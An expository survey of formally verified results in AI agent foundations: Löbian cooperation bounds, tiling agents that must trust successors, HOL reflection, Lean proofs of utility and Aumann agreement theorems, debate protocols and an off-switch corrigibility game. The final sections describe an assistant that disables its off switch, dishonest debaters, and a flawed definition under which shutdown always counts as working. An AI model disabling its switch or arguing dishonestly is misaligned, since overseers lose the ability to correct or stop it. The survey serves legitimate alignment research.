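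### How large does k have to be?

The bounded Löb theorem shows that two DupocBots cooperate above some threshold, but doesn't give its value. Finding it is the first problem, MAIS-01, in Levine's collection of open problems for mathematicians. Suppose S proves □P → P in at most k symbols, where □P means that S has a proof of P of any length. By Löb's theorem, S also proves P. Let F(k, |P|) be the most symbols that the shortest proof of P can need, given k and the length |P| of P. This maximum exists because only finitely many sentences and proofs have a given length. Levine asks how fast F grows, and in particular asks for a polynomial upper bound with explicit constants for one standard proof system.

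For S, the polynomial part of the question may already have an answer. In the eleven-line derivation of Löb's theorem, the steps that add the most length are the two applications of D1, which turn a proof of a sentence into a proof that the sentence is provable. Duclaux and colleagues have a polynomial bound for this operation. The remaining lines should add at most a polynomial in the length of P. Together, these bounds would make F polynomial, but they wouldn't give the explicit constants that Levine wants.

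In the second part of MAIS-01, Levine asks for a specific system and coding in which one can establish the "internal domination" that Critch's theorem requires, and then for an explicit threshold for two bounded FairBots, found using "the repaired cooperation argument". The argument needed repair because in July 2026, while checking the problem for Levine, the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof of Critch's theorem. The model proposed a repair, which Levine's collection lists as MAIS-P2, and Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis on 28 July.

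"Internal domination" suggests what the correction was about. In step 2 of the proof, the combined proof has to fit within the limit f(k) for all large k, and S has to prove that it does. Some computable functions grow fast enough, but S can't prove it, so the step fails for them. With f(k) = k, the necessary inequality is elementary and S can prove it.

Levine notes that Duclaux and colleagues have a Lean proof of a version of the theorem, in what he calls a bespoke proof calculus. He wrote this in September, and the November development uses PA with two extra constants and an ordinary sequent calculus. It therefore seems to supply the specific system and the internal inequality that he asks for. It doesn't supply the threshold, because the completeness theorem gives proofs of unknown length.

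A rough calculation shows why explicit numbers matter. Suppose step 2 deals with proofs of length (log₂ k)², and checking a proof of length ℓ takes exactly ℓ¹⁶ symbols. The total is then (log₂ k)³², which stays above k until k reaches 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. No computer could search through all proofs up to that length, so on this bound alone, the theorem would not establish cooperation between any programs that could exist. The true threshold may be far lower, since degree 16 is only an upper bound and a good proof of cooperation needn't follow the general method.

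Programs based on Payor's lemma might do much better. Suppose each member of the group in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* cooperates if it finds a proof, of length at most k, that □ₘE → E, where E is "everyone in the group cooperates" and m is half of k. If E had a proof of length at most m, a few more steps would give a proof of □ₘE → E. For large k this proof would fit within the limit, so everyone would find it and cooperate. This argument proves □ₘE → E. S can give the proof once for all large k, and substituting a particular k adds a length that grows only with log k, so every member finds a proof. S never has to verify one of its own proofs symbol by symbol, which is the operation with the degree-16 bound. This is only a sketch, but formalizing it with the existing Lean library would be manageable.

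Levine also suggests an experiment that needs no new theory. One would implement proof search in a weak system, supply two explicit agents, and record the smallest k at which they cooperate. Repeating this for a family of agents would show whether this k grows polynomially with the length of the agents' descriptions.

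## Agents that must trust their successors' proofs

FairBot only has to predict one move by another program, but an agent that builds a successor or rewrites its own code has to approve in advance everything the new version will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve further ones, like a repeating pattern of tiles. According to the forum announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the straightforward way of formalizing such an agent runs into an obstacle that the paper names after Löb.

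### Where the inference fails

Suppose agent A uses a theory T, such as PA, and takes an action only if it finds a T-proof that the action is safe. A wants to build B, which is faster but follows the same rule with the same theory. A reasons as follows:

1. B takes an action b only if it has found a T-proof of "b is safe".
2. So if B takes b, then □(b is safe).
3. So if B takes b, then b is safe.

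A can establish the first two lines by reading B's code. For the third, A needs T to prove □(b is safe) → (b is safe) for every action b that B might choose. By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only when it already proves that b is safe. So A could complete the argument for all actions only if T proved that every action is safe, even harmful ones such as flooding the building.

A also can't show that B will never flood the building by proving that there is no T-proof that flooding is safe, because a consistent T can't prove that any particular sentence has no T-proof.

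A can still approve B for actions A has checked itself, but then there is little point in building B. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that a self-modifying machine has the same problem, since it can't even affirm that its current reasoning is sound.

### Descending chains and parametric polymorphism

One workaround is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be PA, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus all sentences of the form "if Tₙ proves φ, then φ". An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve one that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈, and so on. After a hundred replacements, the agent uses PA and can't approve a successor that also uses PA. Starting with a stronger theory in the sequence only postpones this, and each successor, though meant to be an improvement, can prove less than the agent that built it.

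The tiling paper also contains two constructions of endless sequences of agents in which, as *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* puts it, nobody's deductive power falls below a level fixed at the start. The idea that researchers later took to a proof assistant is parametric polymorphism. All agents use the same theory T, which has a constant κ for an unspecified natural number. In simplified form, T consists of PA and, for every formula φ(κ), the axiom

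> if κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

These axioms refer to provability in T itself, which the diagonal lemma allows. They don't make T inconsistent, because they are true for every value of κ. If κ is 0, they hold trivially. If all of T's axioms are true when κ is n, then everything T proves is true when κ is n, so the new axioms are true when κ is n + 1. Löb's theorem doesn't cause a problem here because the axioms lead from a proof about κ to a conclusion about κ − 1. Even if φ doesn't contain κ, the axioms let T infer φ from its provability only if κ > 0, and T can't prove that κ > 0.

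The agent's goal has to count down as well. Let A's goal be that neither A nor its next κ successors cause a flood, and let A build B only if T proves the same statement about B. If κ is 0, A only has to avoid causing a flood itself. Otherwise, the proof about B and the axiom together imply that neither B nor B's next κ − 1 successors cause a flood, which is what A needs. B can use the same argument and the same theory for its own successor.

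This works for goals that require nothing bad to happen. Suppose the goal is instead that A or one of its next κ successors presses a button. A has to allow for κ being 0, so it has to press the button itself. That prevents an endless series of agents from each leaving the job to the next, but it also means A can't delegate the job at all.

Another proposal, *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), changes the logic of belief so that Löb's theorem isn't derivable. It models agents that hold beliefs only on strong evidence and don't always know whether they know something. This logic may describe people well, but it doesn't help an agent that acts on proofs in PA, because the derivability conditions are facts about PA that the agent can't give up.

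### HOL inside HOL

An agent that reasons about its own proof checker needs a description of that checker in the checker's own logic. In 2006 John Harrison verified a model of HOL Light's kernel in HOL Light. If HOL is consistent, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out a proof of its consistency in HOL. *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* instead proves HOL's consistency in HOL with an extra axiom about large sets, and proves in ordinary HOL that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.

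Harrison's model left out the rules for defining new constants and types. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added them in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, working in HOL4. Their main theorem is that HOL is sound, meaning that whatever its rules derive is true in all models. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out a proof of this in HOL, because soundness in this sense doesn't imply that any model exists. They also produced a verified kernel in CakeML, a programming language designed for verified software, and found several errors in an earlier formal description of HOL's semantics.

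True self-verification would require the verified kernel to check the proof of its own correctness. Kumar and colleagues point out that even this wouldn't be conclusive, since a broken checker might accept a wrong proof about itself.

### The reflection theorem and what it assumes

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, used this work to derive statements of the form "if φ is provable, then φ". They call the logic of HOL4 outer HOL and the copy defined within it inner HOL. The argument has four steps:

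1. Suppose inner HOL proves the coded version of φ.
2. By soundness, coded φ is true in every model of inner HOL, and so in one particular model.
3. In that model, coded φ means the same as φ does in outer HOL.
4. So φ is true.

Most of the effort went into the third step. For each φ, a program of about 1,800 lines works up from the formula's smallest parts and proves in HOL4 that the two meanings agree. About 1,000 lines of proof script support it.

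MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the result, says that theory alone might have left researchers with a poor sense of where the engineering difficulties lie. The most important surprise came from HOL's type variables. A constant such as list length exists for lists of every type, and the model has to give each instance that φ uses its own interpretation.

The second step needs a model of HOL, and HOL can't prove that there is one. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume a type μ whose size is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, which means three things:

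- μ is uncountable.
- If a set is smaller than μ, so is the set of all its subsets.
- A union of fewer than μ sets, each smaller than μ, is itself smaller than μ.

No amount of building up from smaller sets in these ways reaches the size of μ, so μ has room for a whole universe of sets in which to interpret HOL's types. Fallenstein and Kumar note that the assumption is stronger than necessary, but set theorists know it well. They proved in HOL4 that it supplies the set theory on which the soundness theorem relies. The result, where `ind` is HOL's basic infinite type, is:

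> If μ is strongly inaccessible and larger than `ind`, and inner HOL proves φ, then φ.

The theorem covers every φ that doesn't mention μ or any other type variable. If φ is false, the theorem implies that inner HOL has no proof of it. The assumption about μ is a hypothesis of the theorem, so HOL4 needs no new axiom. But HOL4 can't prove that any type satisfies this hypothesis, because it would then prove its own consistency.

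### Making trust last through many updates

The reflection theorem justifies only one step of trust, because outer HOL assumes a strongly inaccessible cardinal that the inner proof can't assume. If the inner proof is allowed to assume one such cardinal, the outer theorem must assume two. In general, trusting proofs that assume n of these cardinals requires assuming n + 1, so there is again a descending chain, this time of cardinals instead of theories.

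To avoid running out, Fallenstein and Kumar leave the number as a variable, as in parametric polymorphism. They call their version model polymorphism. Let LCA(t) mean, roughly, that μ is at the top of a chain of t strongly inaccessible cardinals. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself. Safe(t, v) means that version v, and any updates it permits, behave safely for t updates. The current version installs v only with a proof in inner HOL that

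> for all t, LCA(t) → Safe(t, v).

HOL4 then proves, for each v with such a proof, that

> for all t, LCA(t + 1) → Safe(t, v).

The extra cardinal requires no further assumption, because a proof that the original system is safe for t + 1 updates may already assume LCA(t + 1). The proof then needs only that each version the system installs is safe for t more updates, which the theorem gives. The conclusion about the original system has the same form as the statement required of v, so v can use the same reasoning about the version after it, even if that version has a different replacement mechanism.

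The final guarantee depends on LCA(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar observe that a Mahlo cardinal, a much stronger assumption, provides a model of HOL where this holds. They describe a Mahlo cardinal as a strongly inaccessible cardinal κ with κ strongly inaccessible cardinals up to and including itself. That property is weaker than being Mahlo but still stronger than the scheme needs, since one inaccessible cardinal above infinitely many others would be enough.

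HOL4 has checked the trust principle, and the automation produces the theorem for any suitable predicate Safe. HOL4 has not checked an agent that uses the principle, and the operating system is only an illustration.

### The unfinished Botworld agent

The next step was to build an agent that could turn itself into a provably safe agent with the same overall design. Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, chose to do this in Botworld, a grid world with fixed rules in which robots can build, inspect, destroy and program other robots.

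The agent has two parts. A complicated, untrusted suggester proposes a command together with a proof that it is no worse than a default command. A simple verifier checks the proof and outputs the proposed command if the proof is valid, or the default if it isn't.

By early 2017 they had a HOL formalization of Botworld, a design for the agent and a partial proof of its correctness. The library for model polymorphism was still in progress, as was Candle, the verified theorem prover that the agent would use. Two problems slowed them down:

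- *Running new code.* The agent should be able to run whatever suggester it is given, but a verified way to evaluate code at run time was still a research topic. They had to splice the suggester's code into the agent instead.
- *Size.* The suggester's proofs have to include a copy of Botworld, the utility function and the machinery of model polymorphism, all inside inner HOL. The time their reflection library took grew faster than the number of definitions.

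Kumar and Fallenstein estimated that finishing the agent would take another four person-years, on top of more than 25 for the software it builds on. Nobody appears to have finished it, or to have mechanized either polymorphic scheme any further. The formalization of HOL has had other uses. For example, Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach's *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* builds on it to prove the consistency of a version of HOL in which one constant can have different definitions at different types.

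Research on tiling has moved away from proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results for agents that maximize expected utility. It follows a remark by Stuart Armstrong that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. An arithmetical version of parametric polymorphism might now be easier to check, since it needs no large cardinals and Duclaux and colleagues have already added constants to PA in Lean.

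### Does trust have to be a theorem?

Some critics think the obstacle comes from wrongly requiring A to prove its logic sound within that same logic. Anyone who acts on a proof already relies on the logic being sound without first proving this, as mathematicians do with PA every day. If A would act on a proof that it found itself, it has the same reason to act on that proof when B finds it. On this view, trust concerns how the logic relates to the world, and Löb's theorem shows only that the logic can't express that trust.

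Defenders of the original argument reply that this leaves open what A should do differently. A's rule is to act only on a proof that the action is safe. If the rule stays the same, A still has no proof that building B is safe, so it doesn't build B, whatever we say about its beliefs. If A gets a new rule that lets it rely on T being sound, it in effect uses a stronger theory, T plus "T is sound". It can then trust agents that use T, but not agents that also have the new rule, which include copies of itself.

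The critics answer that B's beliefs don't matter as long as B produces valid T-proofs. This is right if B only searches for proofs and hands them to A, as Botworld's suggester does, because A can check each one. The answer doesn't work once B acts on its own and can change the checker, because A then has to approve B's future decisions without seeing the proofs behind them.

Designs that keep a fixed checker avoid the problem. Fallenstein and Kumar note that if every update must leave the replacement mechanism unchanged, the designers need to show only once that the checker and its logic are sound. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), an agent rewrites its own tools and workflow, but a problem counts as solved only when a trusted copy of Lean accepts the proof.

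The theorem prover Milawa lets users replace its whole checker if the old checker first accepts a proof that everything the new one can prove was already provable. Milawa never has to prove itself sound, because each new checker inherits the soundness of the old one. Magnus Myreen and Jared Davis proved Milawa sound in a separate prover, HOL4, down to the machine code. Under the replacement rule, an update may help Milawa find proofs faster, but it cannot add to what Milawa can prove.

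The closest recent mechanization, Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), follows the same pattern. It describes a tower of interpreters, each of which runs the one below and can change how it works. A change takes effect only if it comes with a Lean proof that it is a conservative extension, meaning it adds behaviour without altering what already worked. For example, the system accepts a change that makes `(2 3 4)`, previously meaningless, multiply its numbers to give 24 while `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3, but it rejects a change that would double every numerical result.

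The criteria for accepting changes can change with approval from one level up, but the Lean kernel stays fixed. Amin's open questions include the proof theory of iterated reflection, which the polymorphic schemes were meant to provide for agents. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) also has Lean proofs with no added axioms, but they concern what self-improving agents can compute, not whether one version can trust the next.

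## Checked theorems about preferences, agreement and oversight

Alignment research also borrows theorems from economics and complexity theory. Proof assistants have checked the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem, Aumann's agreement theorem and a theorem about debate between AI systems. None of these requires encoding proofs in arithmetic, so their machine-checked proofs are far shorter than those in provability logic, and the hypotheses are harder to get right than the proofs.

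### The utility theorem

A lottery assigns a probability to each of finitely many outcomes. The lottery mix(p, q, α) plays lottery p with probability α and lottery q otherwise. Write p ≽ q if the agent considers p at least as good as q, p ≻ q if it strictly prefers p, and p ~ q if it is indifferent. The four axioms are:

- *Completeness.* For any two lotteries, p ≽ q or q ≽ p.
- *Transitivity.* If p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
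- *Continuity.* If p ≻ q ≻ r, then some mixture of p and r is strictly better than q, and another is strictly worse.
- *Independence.* For any r and any α above 0 and up to 1, p ≽ q exactly when mix(p, r, α) ≽ mix(q, r, α).

If an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that p ≽ q exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high under p as under q. Any other such function has the form au + b, where a > 0.

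The main step of the proof finds, for each outcome, a lottery between the best and worst outcomes that the agent values equally. Suppose an agent ranks a holiday in Paris above one in Rome, and Rome above a remote village. Consider the lottery that gives Paris with probability α and the village otherwise. By independence, the lottery gets strictly better as α rises. Let α* be the greatest lower bound of the values of α at which the lottery beats Rome. If the lottery at α* were strictly better than Rome, continuity would give a smaller α at which it was still better, so α* would not be a lower bound. If it were strictly worse, continuity would give a larger α at which it was still worse, so α* would not be the greatest lower bound. The agent is therefore indifferent between Rome and the lottery at α*, and u(Rome) is α*.

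Suppose u(Rome) is 0.7. In a lottery that gives Rome or the village with equal probability, independence lets us replace Rome with its equivalent, a 70% chance of Paris. This gives a 35% chance of Paris, which matches the lottery's expected utility of 0.35. The same replacement turns every lottery into some chance of the best outcome, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

### A continuity axiom that allows only indifference

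Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, follows this route in Lean. The paper's continuity axiom, slightly simplified, is:

```lean
continuity : ∀ p q r, pref p q → pref q r → ¬ pref r p →
  ∃ α β, 0 < α ∧ α < 1 ∧ 0 < β ∧ β < 1 ∧
    strictPref (mix p r α) q ∧ strictPref q (mix p r β)
```

Here `pref p q` means p ≽ q, so the axiom also applies when q is the same lottery as p. Suppose the agent strictly prefers p to r, and take q to be p. The axiom then requires some mixture of p and r to be strictly better than p. But independence makes every such mixture strictly worse than p, which Li proves as the first claim on the way to the theorem. So the agent can't strictly prefer p to r. Since p and r were arbitrary, only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy the printed axioms, and its utility function is constant.

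The existence proof can be valid and still establish almost nothing, because it covers only this one agent. An axiom report would not show the problem, because the continuity condition is one of the theorem's hypotheses.

An easy repair is to have the axiom require p ≻ q and q ≻ r, as in the list above. The calibration step then has to treat the cases where q is as good as p or as r separately, with α* equal to 1 or 0 respectively. Uniqueness isn't affected mathematically, because any two utility functions u and v that rank all lotteries the same way are related by v = au + b, whatever axioms the ranking satisfies.

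Trying to prove that an agent maximizing an ordinary utility function satisfies every axiom would have exposed the mistake. Li reports having proved this, but the code given for it proves only independence, which holds for all utility functions. An attempt to prove continuity the same way would have failed for any function that isn't constant.

The earlier Isabelle development, *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2018) in the Archive of Formal Proofs, includes this test as half of its main result. It proves that the axioms are both necessary and sufficient for an expected utility function to exist. Since every expected utility maximizer satisfies the axioms, they can't reduce to total indifference. In the entry's main file, *Theory Neumann_Morgenstern_Utility_Theorem*, Julian Parsert states independence as a single "if and only if" axiom, while Li uses one axiom for strict preference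 and another for indifference. Li proves that the two axioms imply the single one. Parsert builds on Isabelle's probability library, while Li defines lotteries from scratch.

The Isabelle version is the better choice for anyone who wants to build on a checked utility theorem. Some work on ideal agents drops continuity, and the forum post *Math appendix for* "Why you must maximize expected utility" gives pen-and-paper proofs of results that don't assume it.

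### Does the Lean code ground AI alignment?

Li presents the formalization as a rigorous foundation for AI alignment, reward learning and safe exploration. The printed code for these applications contains much less than the prose describes.

| Claim in the prose | What the code contains |
|---|---|
| An aligned system's preferences respect clear human preferences | A condition that appears to point the wrong way |
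| The safety constraint sets "provable upper bounds on catastrophic outcomes" | A condition that every preference relation satisfies |
| Reward models learned from suitable data are provably rational | An added axiom that asserts this |
| The verified code can be run to find utilities | A placeholder that returns 0 for every outcome |
| Safe exploration policies have verified limits on regret | No statement about regret, and a safety condition that whoever defines a policy has to prove |

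The first two rows come from a definition of an aligned system. The definition's safety constraint requires that, for every lottery p that gives a catastrophe a nonzero probability, some lottery q satisfies q ≽ p. Every lottery is at least as good as itself, so q can be p, and even a system that ranks catastrophes highest meets the constraint.

The condition about human preferences applies when every lottery that humans rank no higher than p is also ranked no higher than q. Humans then consider q at least as good as p, yet the code requires the system to consider p at least as good as q. This reading assumes that the human relation has the same direction as `pref`, which the code doesn't specify. The direction makes no practical difference because the definition also includes the faulty continuity axiom, so every system that meets the definition is indifferent between all lotteries, including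 certain catastrophe.

The axiom about reward models is inconsistent. A reward model in the code consists of a utility function and a preference relation. By default, the relation is the one that the utility function implies, but a user can supply another. Suppose the relation holds only between one lottery and a different one, and the dataset contains only this pair. The dataset isn't empty, doesn't contradict itself and fits the model, which is all that the axiom requires. The axiom then implies that the relation is complete, which is false, and Lean can prove anything from this contradiction. If the code always used the relation that the utility function implies, it wouldn't need an axiom, because comparing two numbers is always complete and transitive.

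A comment in the section on running the code lists utilities of 0.85 for Apple's stock and 0.72 for Microsoft's. The command that would compute them is disabled, and the function it calls returns 0 for both stocks.

Even a flawless utility theorem would not support the claims that the prose bases on it. The theorem implies that an agent with coherent preferences acts as if it maximized some utility function, but it does not restrict which one. If u represents an agent's preferences, then −u represents the exact opposite preferences, which are equally coherent.

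Later Lean work has better safeguards. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* includes an automatic test of which axioms each of its 56 declarations uses, so the build fails if anyone adds an axiom. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026) extends Li's research to other representations of preferences. Its main theorems assume the hard construction as one explicit hypothesis, and Lean checks that this hypothesis is necessary and doesn't follow from the basic axioms.

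### Aumann's theorem on a four-state example

Unlike the utility theorem, which concerns a single agent, Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem concerns two agents who start with the same probabilities and then receive different information. If their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal (*Aumann's theorem beyond ontology*, 2026). Common knowledge means that each agent knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

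Suppose there are four equally likely states, and Alice and Bob each want to know the probability of the event E = {1, 4}. Each learns only which group of states contains the true one.

| True state | Alice's group | Her probability of E | Bob's group | His probability of E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2} | 1/2 | {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 |
| 2 | {1, 2} | 1/2 | {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 |
| 3 | {3, 4} | 1/2 | {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 |
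| 4 | {3, 4} | 1/2 | {4} | 1 |

Let the true state be 1. Alice's probability is 1/2 in every state, so Bob knows it. Alice knows that the state is 1 or 2, so she knows that Bob's probability is 1/3. They know each other's probabilities and still disagree.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Bob's probability isn't common knowledge. Bob thinks the state might be 3. In state 3, Alice would think it might be 4, and in state 4 his probability would be 1. So Bob doesn't know that Alice knows his probability.

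Now Bob announces 1/3, which publicly rules out state 4. Alice already knew this, so her probability stays at 1/2. In state 3 it would now be 0, so her announcement of 1/2 rules out state 3. Bob is left with {1, 2} and moves to 1/2, so they agree.

The proof uses the smallest set C that contains the true state and is made up of whole groups for Alice and also of whole groups for Bob. In the table, C is all four states before the announcements and {1, 2} after them. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it is true in every state in C. If Alice's probability for E is a in each of her groups within C, then the probability of E given C is an average of those values, so it is also a. The same argument with Bob's groups shows that it also equals his probability b, so a = b.

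### What the Lean proof revealed about the assumptions

Aaronson reports in *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem* that Scott Kominers of Harvard and a group from the startup Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the theorem at a workshop in Paris, fifty years after Aumann's paper. According to the code repository, Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree*, the company's AI system AxiomProver received the inputs for two theorems and proved both. The group then tidied the formalization of Aumann's theorem by hand, but left the other, a version for approximate belief, as AxiomProver wrote it.

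Lichtenberg (2026), in *Economists have been teaching an unproven proof for 50 years*, says the theorem had never been mathematically proven until then. This is wrong, since the short averaging argument above already proves it for finitely many states. In the same article, Kominers makes the more modest point that the proof "was implicitly relying on more than people realized".

Aumann assumed a common prior, meaning that Alice and Bob start with the same probability for everything. Michael Frank Martin, a reader of Aaronson's blog, says the Lean proof needs only that their prior probabilities for E given C are equal. They could then start with different probabilities for states outside C, and even for states within C if the differences cancel out.

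Aaronson had asked what the formalization taught anyone, since people have known for half a century that agents with different priors can agree to disagree. Martin's answer is correct but less striking than it sounds. When Alice's and Bob's probabilities for E are common knowledge, the averaging argument shows that each equals that person's original probability for E given C. Assuming that the two original probabilities are equal is therefore assuming the conclusion in another form. It is useful to know, though, that the proof uses the common prior at exactly one point. The stronger assumption of a common prior still has a purpose, because one can make it without knowing in advance what E and C will be.

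This matters for alignment research that relies on agreement theorems. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, comments on the same post that he has studied versions with many agents, many objectives and no common prior. He says that in these versions, aligning a system with all human values can be intractable even for agents with unlimited computing power.

### Agreement from approximate belief

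Real people never have common knowledge in the strict sense, so the approximate version is of interest. Someone *p-believes* an event if they give it probability at least p. Two people have common p-belief that their probabilities are a and b if some event D holds in the true state and, whenever D holds, both people p-believe D and p-believe that their probabilities are a and b. In *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, Pacuit and Yang (2025) note that Aumann's theorem is the special case p = 1 and study which properties of belief the general theorem needs.

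The averaging argument still works, with a margin of error. Let x be the probability of E given D, and take all of Alice's groups that overlap D. In each group, she gives E probability a and D probability at least p. So a is a weighted average of x and some other number between 0 and 1, with weight at least p on x, which puts a between px and px + (1 − p). The same is true of b, so a and b differ by at most 1 − p. If p is 0.95, Alice and Bob disagree by at most five percentage points. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proved the first theorem of this kind, and Zvika Neeman later improved the bound.

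With continuous data, the event that Alice's probability is exactly 0.37 usually has probability zero, so nobody p-believes it and the theorem doesn't apply. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) addresses this with a different notion of approximate common knowledge, and covers expected values as well as probabilities. Formalizing its more general theorem would be a natural extension of the Lean work.

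The Aumann proof is the first public result of EconLib, which Kominers and Axiom Math plan as a shared Lean library for economic theory. Two other Lean libraries, both called EconCSLib, appeared within days of each other in June 2026. *EconCSLib* by Bei, Ma and colleagues (2026) covers computational economics in general. Garg (2026) organizes his *EconCSLib* around research papers. A language model writes the Lean code, and people check that the formal statements match the papers' claims. That check alone would not have caught the flaw in Li's continuity axiom, because the paper's prose has the same flaw as the Lean code.

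### Debate with limited provers

The remaining theorem comes from AI safety research. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue over a question and a less capable judge decides who is right. They compared debate to a problem in complexity theory and showed that, with optimal play, it can convince a judge limited to polynomial time of any true statement in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. But their model gives the debaters unlimited computing power and allows no randomness.

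*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes both restrictions. The debaters argue about the result of a long randomized computation that repeatedly consults an oracle, which can stand for human judgement. Each answer is a random bit, just as a person might answer a hard question differently on different days.

*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, a code repository from Google DeepMind, contains a Lean proof that their main protocol for this setting is correct. The players are Alice, Bob and the judge, Vera. At each step:

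1. Alice states the probability that the oracle's next answer is 1.
2. Bob accepts this number or challenges it.
3. If Bob accepts, the protocol draws a random bit with Alice's probability and moves on to the next step.
4. If Bob challenges, Vera consults the oracle repeatedly to estimate the true probability. She decides for or against Alice, and the debate ends.

If Bob never challenges, the last bit is the result.

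An honest Alice estimates each probability by sampling the oracle, and an honest Bob challenges when her number is too far from his own estimate. If Alice is honest, a false challenge by Bob will probably fail. If only Bob is honest, he challenges Alice's large errors but not her small ones. The remaining danger is that many small errors add up to a wrong result.

To exclude this, the theorem assumes that the computation is K-Lipschitz, meaning that if every oracle probability changes by less than δ, the probability of each final result changes by less than Kδ. A computation that picks one of a thousand questions at random and returns the oracle's answer has K = 1. One that returns 1 only if the oracle answers 1 to all thousand questions can have a K of up to 1,000.

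Alice's errors have to stay below a small fraction of 1/K, and estimating a probability this precisely takes on the order of K² samples. Vera makes at most one such estimate, so her work doesn't grow with the length T of the computation. An honest debater has to make one at each of the T steps, and each takes about log T times as many samples to keep an error at any step unlikely, so the total is on the order of K²T log T samples.

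The checked theorem is that honest Alice wins with good probability against every possible Bob when the correct answer is yes, and honest Bob wins against every possible Alice when it is no. The Lean version differs from the paper's in several ways:

- Its computations are programs that draw random values and consult oracles, not Turing machines.
- Only oracle queries count towards running time. Any other calculation is free, and the code doesn't cover memory use.
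- The Lipschitz condition compares the actual oracle with others, while the paper's compares any two oracles. Fewer comparisons make the assumption weaker and the theorem slightly stronger.

Counting only queries makes sense if the oracle is a person whose time is expensive. But it means Lean hasn't checked that the honest players are efficient in every respect, though they do little besides sampling and averaging. Irving explains in the Zulip Chat Archive that he wrote his own type for probability distributions with finitely many possible values because Mathlib's more general version would have required extra proofs that each average exists.

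In the announcement, *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) calls this "a fairly simple theorem" and mentions possibly formalizing later results in the same setting. The new protocol that Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) have since proposed in *Prover-Estimator Debate* would be an obvious candidate for formalization.

Unlike Li's definition of an aligned system, the debate theorem has hypotheses that interesting computations satisfy, and it rules out every dishonest strategy for the opponent. But it takes the oracle's answers as the standard of correctness, so if people judge the individual steps badly, an honest debater will defend the wrong conclusion. It also assumes that one debater plays the honest strategy and does not address whether training produces such a debater.

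## What formalizing the remaining theorems would require

The Lean proof about debate needed short definitions of random bits, oracle queries and averages. Many other agent foundations theorems rest on definitions that nobody has written yet. Mathlib may not supply them soon, because strict human review keeps the library's growth slow (Ilin, 2026, *Lean Pool*).

The unformalized theorems range from results about finite games, which could be stated in Lean today, to results in theories that would need their own libraries. Brief searches on 6 December 2026 found no mechanized version of the shutdown, world-model, infra-Bayesian, logical induction or AIXI theorems, but could have missed work that exists only as a code repository.

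### Shutdown and corrigibility in finite games

In the off-switch game of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, an assistant that could take some action has three moves. It can disable the off switch and act, wait for a human to answer ON or OFF, or shut itself down. It can also send a message. Its score is a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| U₁ | waiting for the human (1 for waiting, −1 otherwise) |
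| U₂ | leaving the switch as likely to work as before (0 at best) |
| U₃ | sending only true messages (1 if all are true, −1 otherwise) |
| U₄ | leaving a list of other measures of the world unchanged (0 at best) |
| U₅ | doing the task (between −B and B) |

The theorem is that if the weights α₁ to α₅ decrease steeply enough, every optimal assistant waits, has U₂ = 0, U₃ = 1 and U₄ = 0, and otherwise does its task as well as it can.

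Mathlib has everything needed for the case of finitely many states: probability distributions, expected values and maxima. Defining the game would take about a page. Lean could check with a single comparison that the assistant waits. Switching from another move to waiting, while keeping the same message, gains 2α₁ and loses at most α₂ on the second term, α₄ on the fourth and 2Bα₅ on the task. The theorem's conditions on the weights make the gain larger than the combined losses.

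The conclusion about the switch is even easier to prove, because of a mistake in a definition. The paper defines the "off" states as all states that result either from the assistant shutting itself down or from the assistant waiting and the human answering OFF. It then calls the switch functional in a state S if waiting there and getting the answer OFF leads to an off state. In Lean, with `f` giving the next state:

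```lean
def offStates : Set State :=
  {s | ∃ S, s = f S .off .none ∨ s = f S .wait .off}

theorem switch_works (S : State) : f S .wait .off ∈ offStates :=
  ⟨S, Or.inr rfl⟩
```

The switch is functional in every state, so even if someone has cut its wire and the assistant keeps running after the human answers OFF, the resulting state still counts as off. U₂ is therefore 0 whatever the assistant does, including when it disables the switch.

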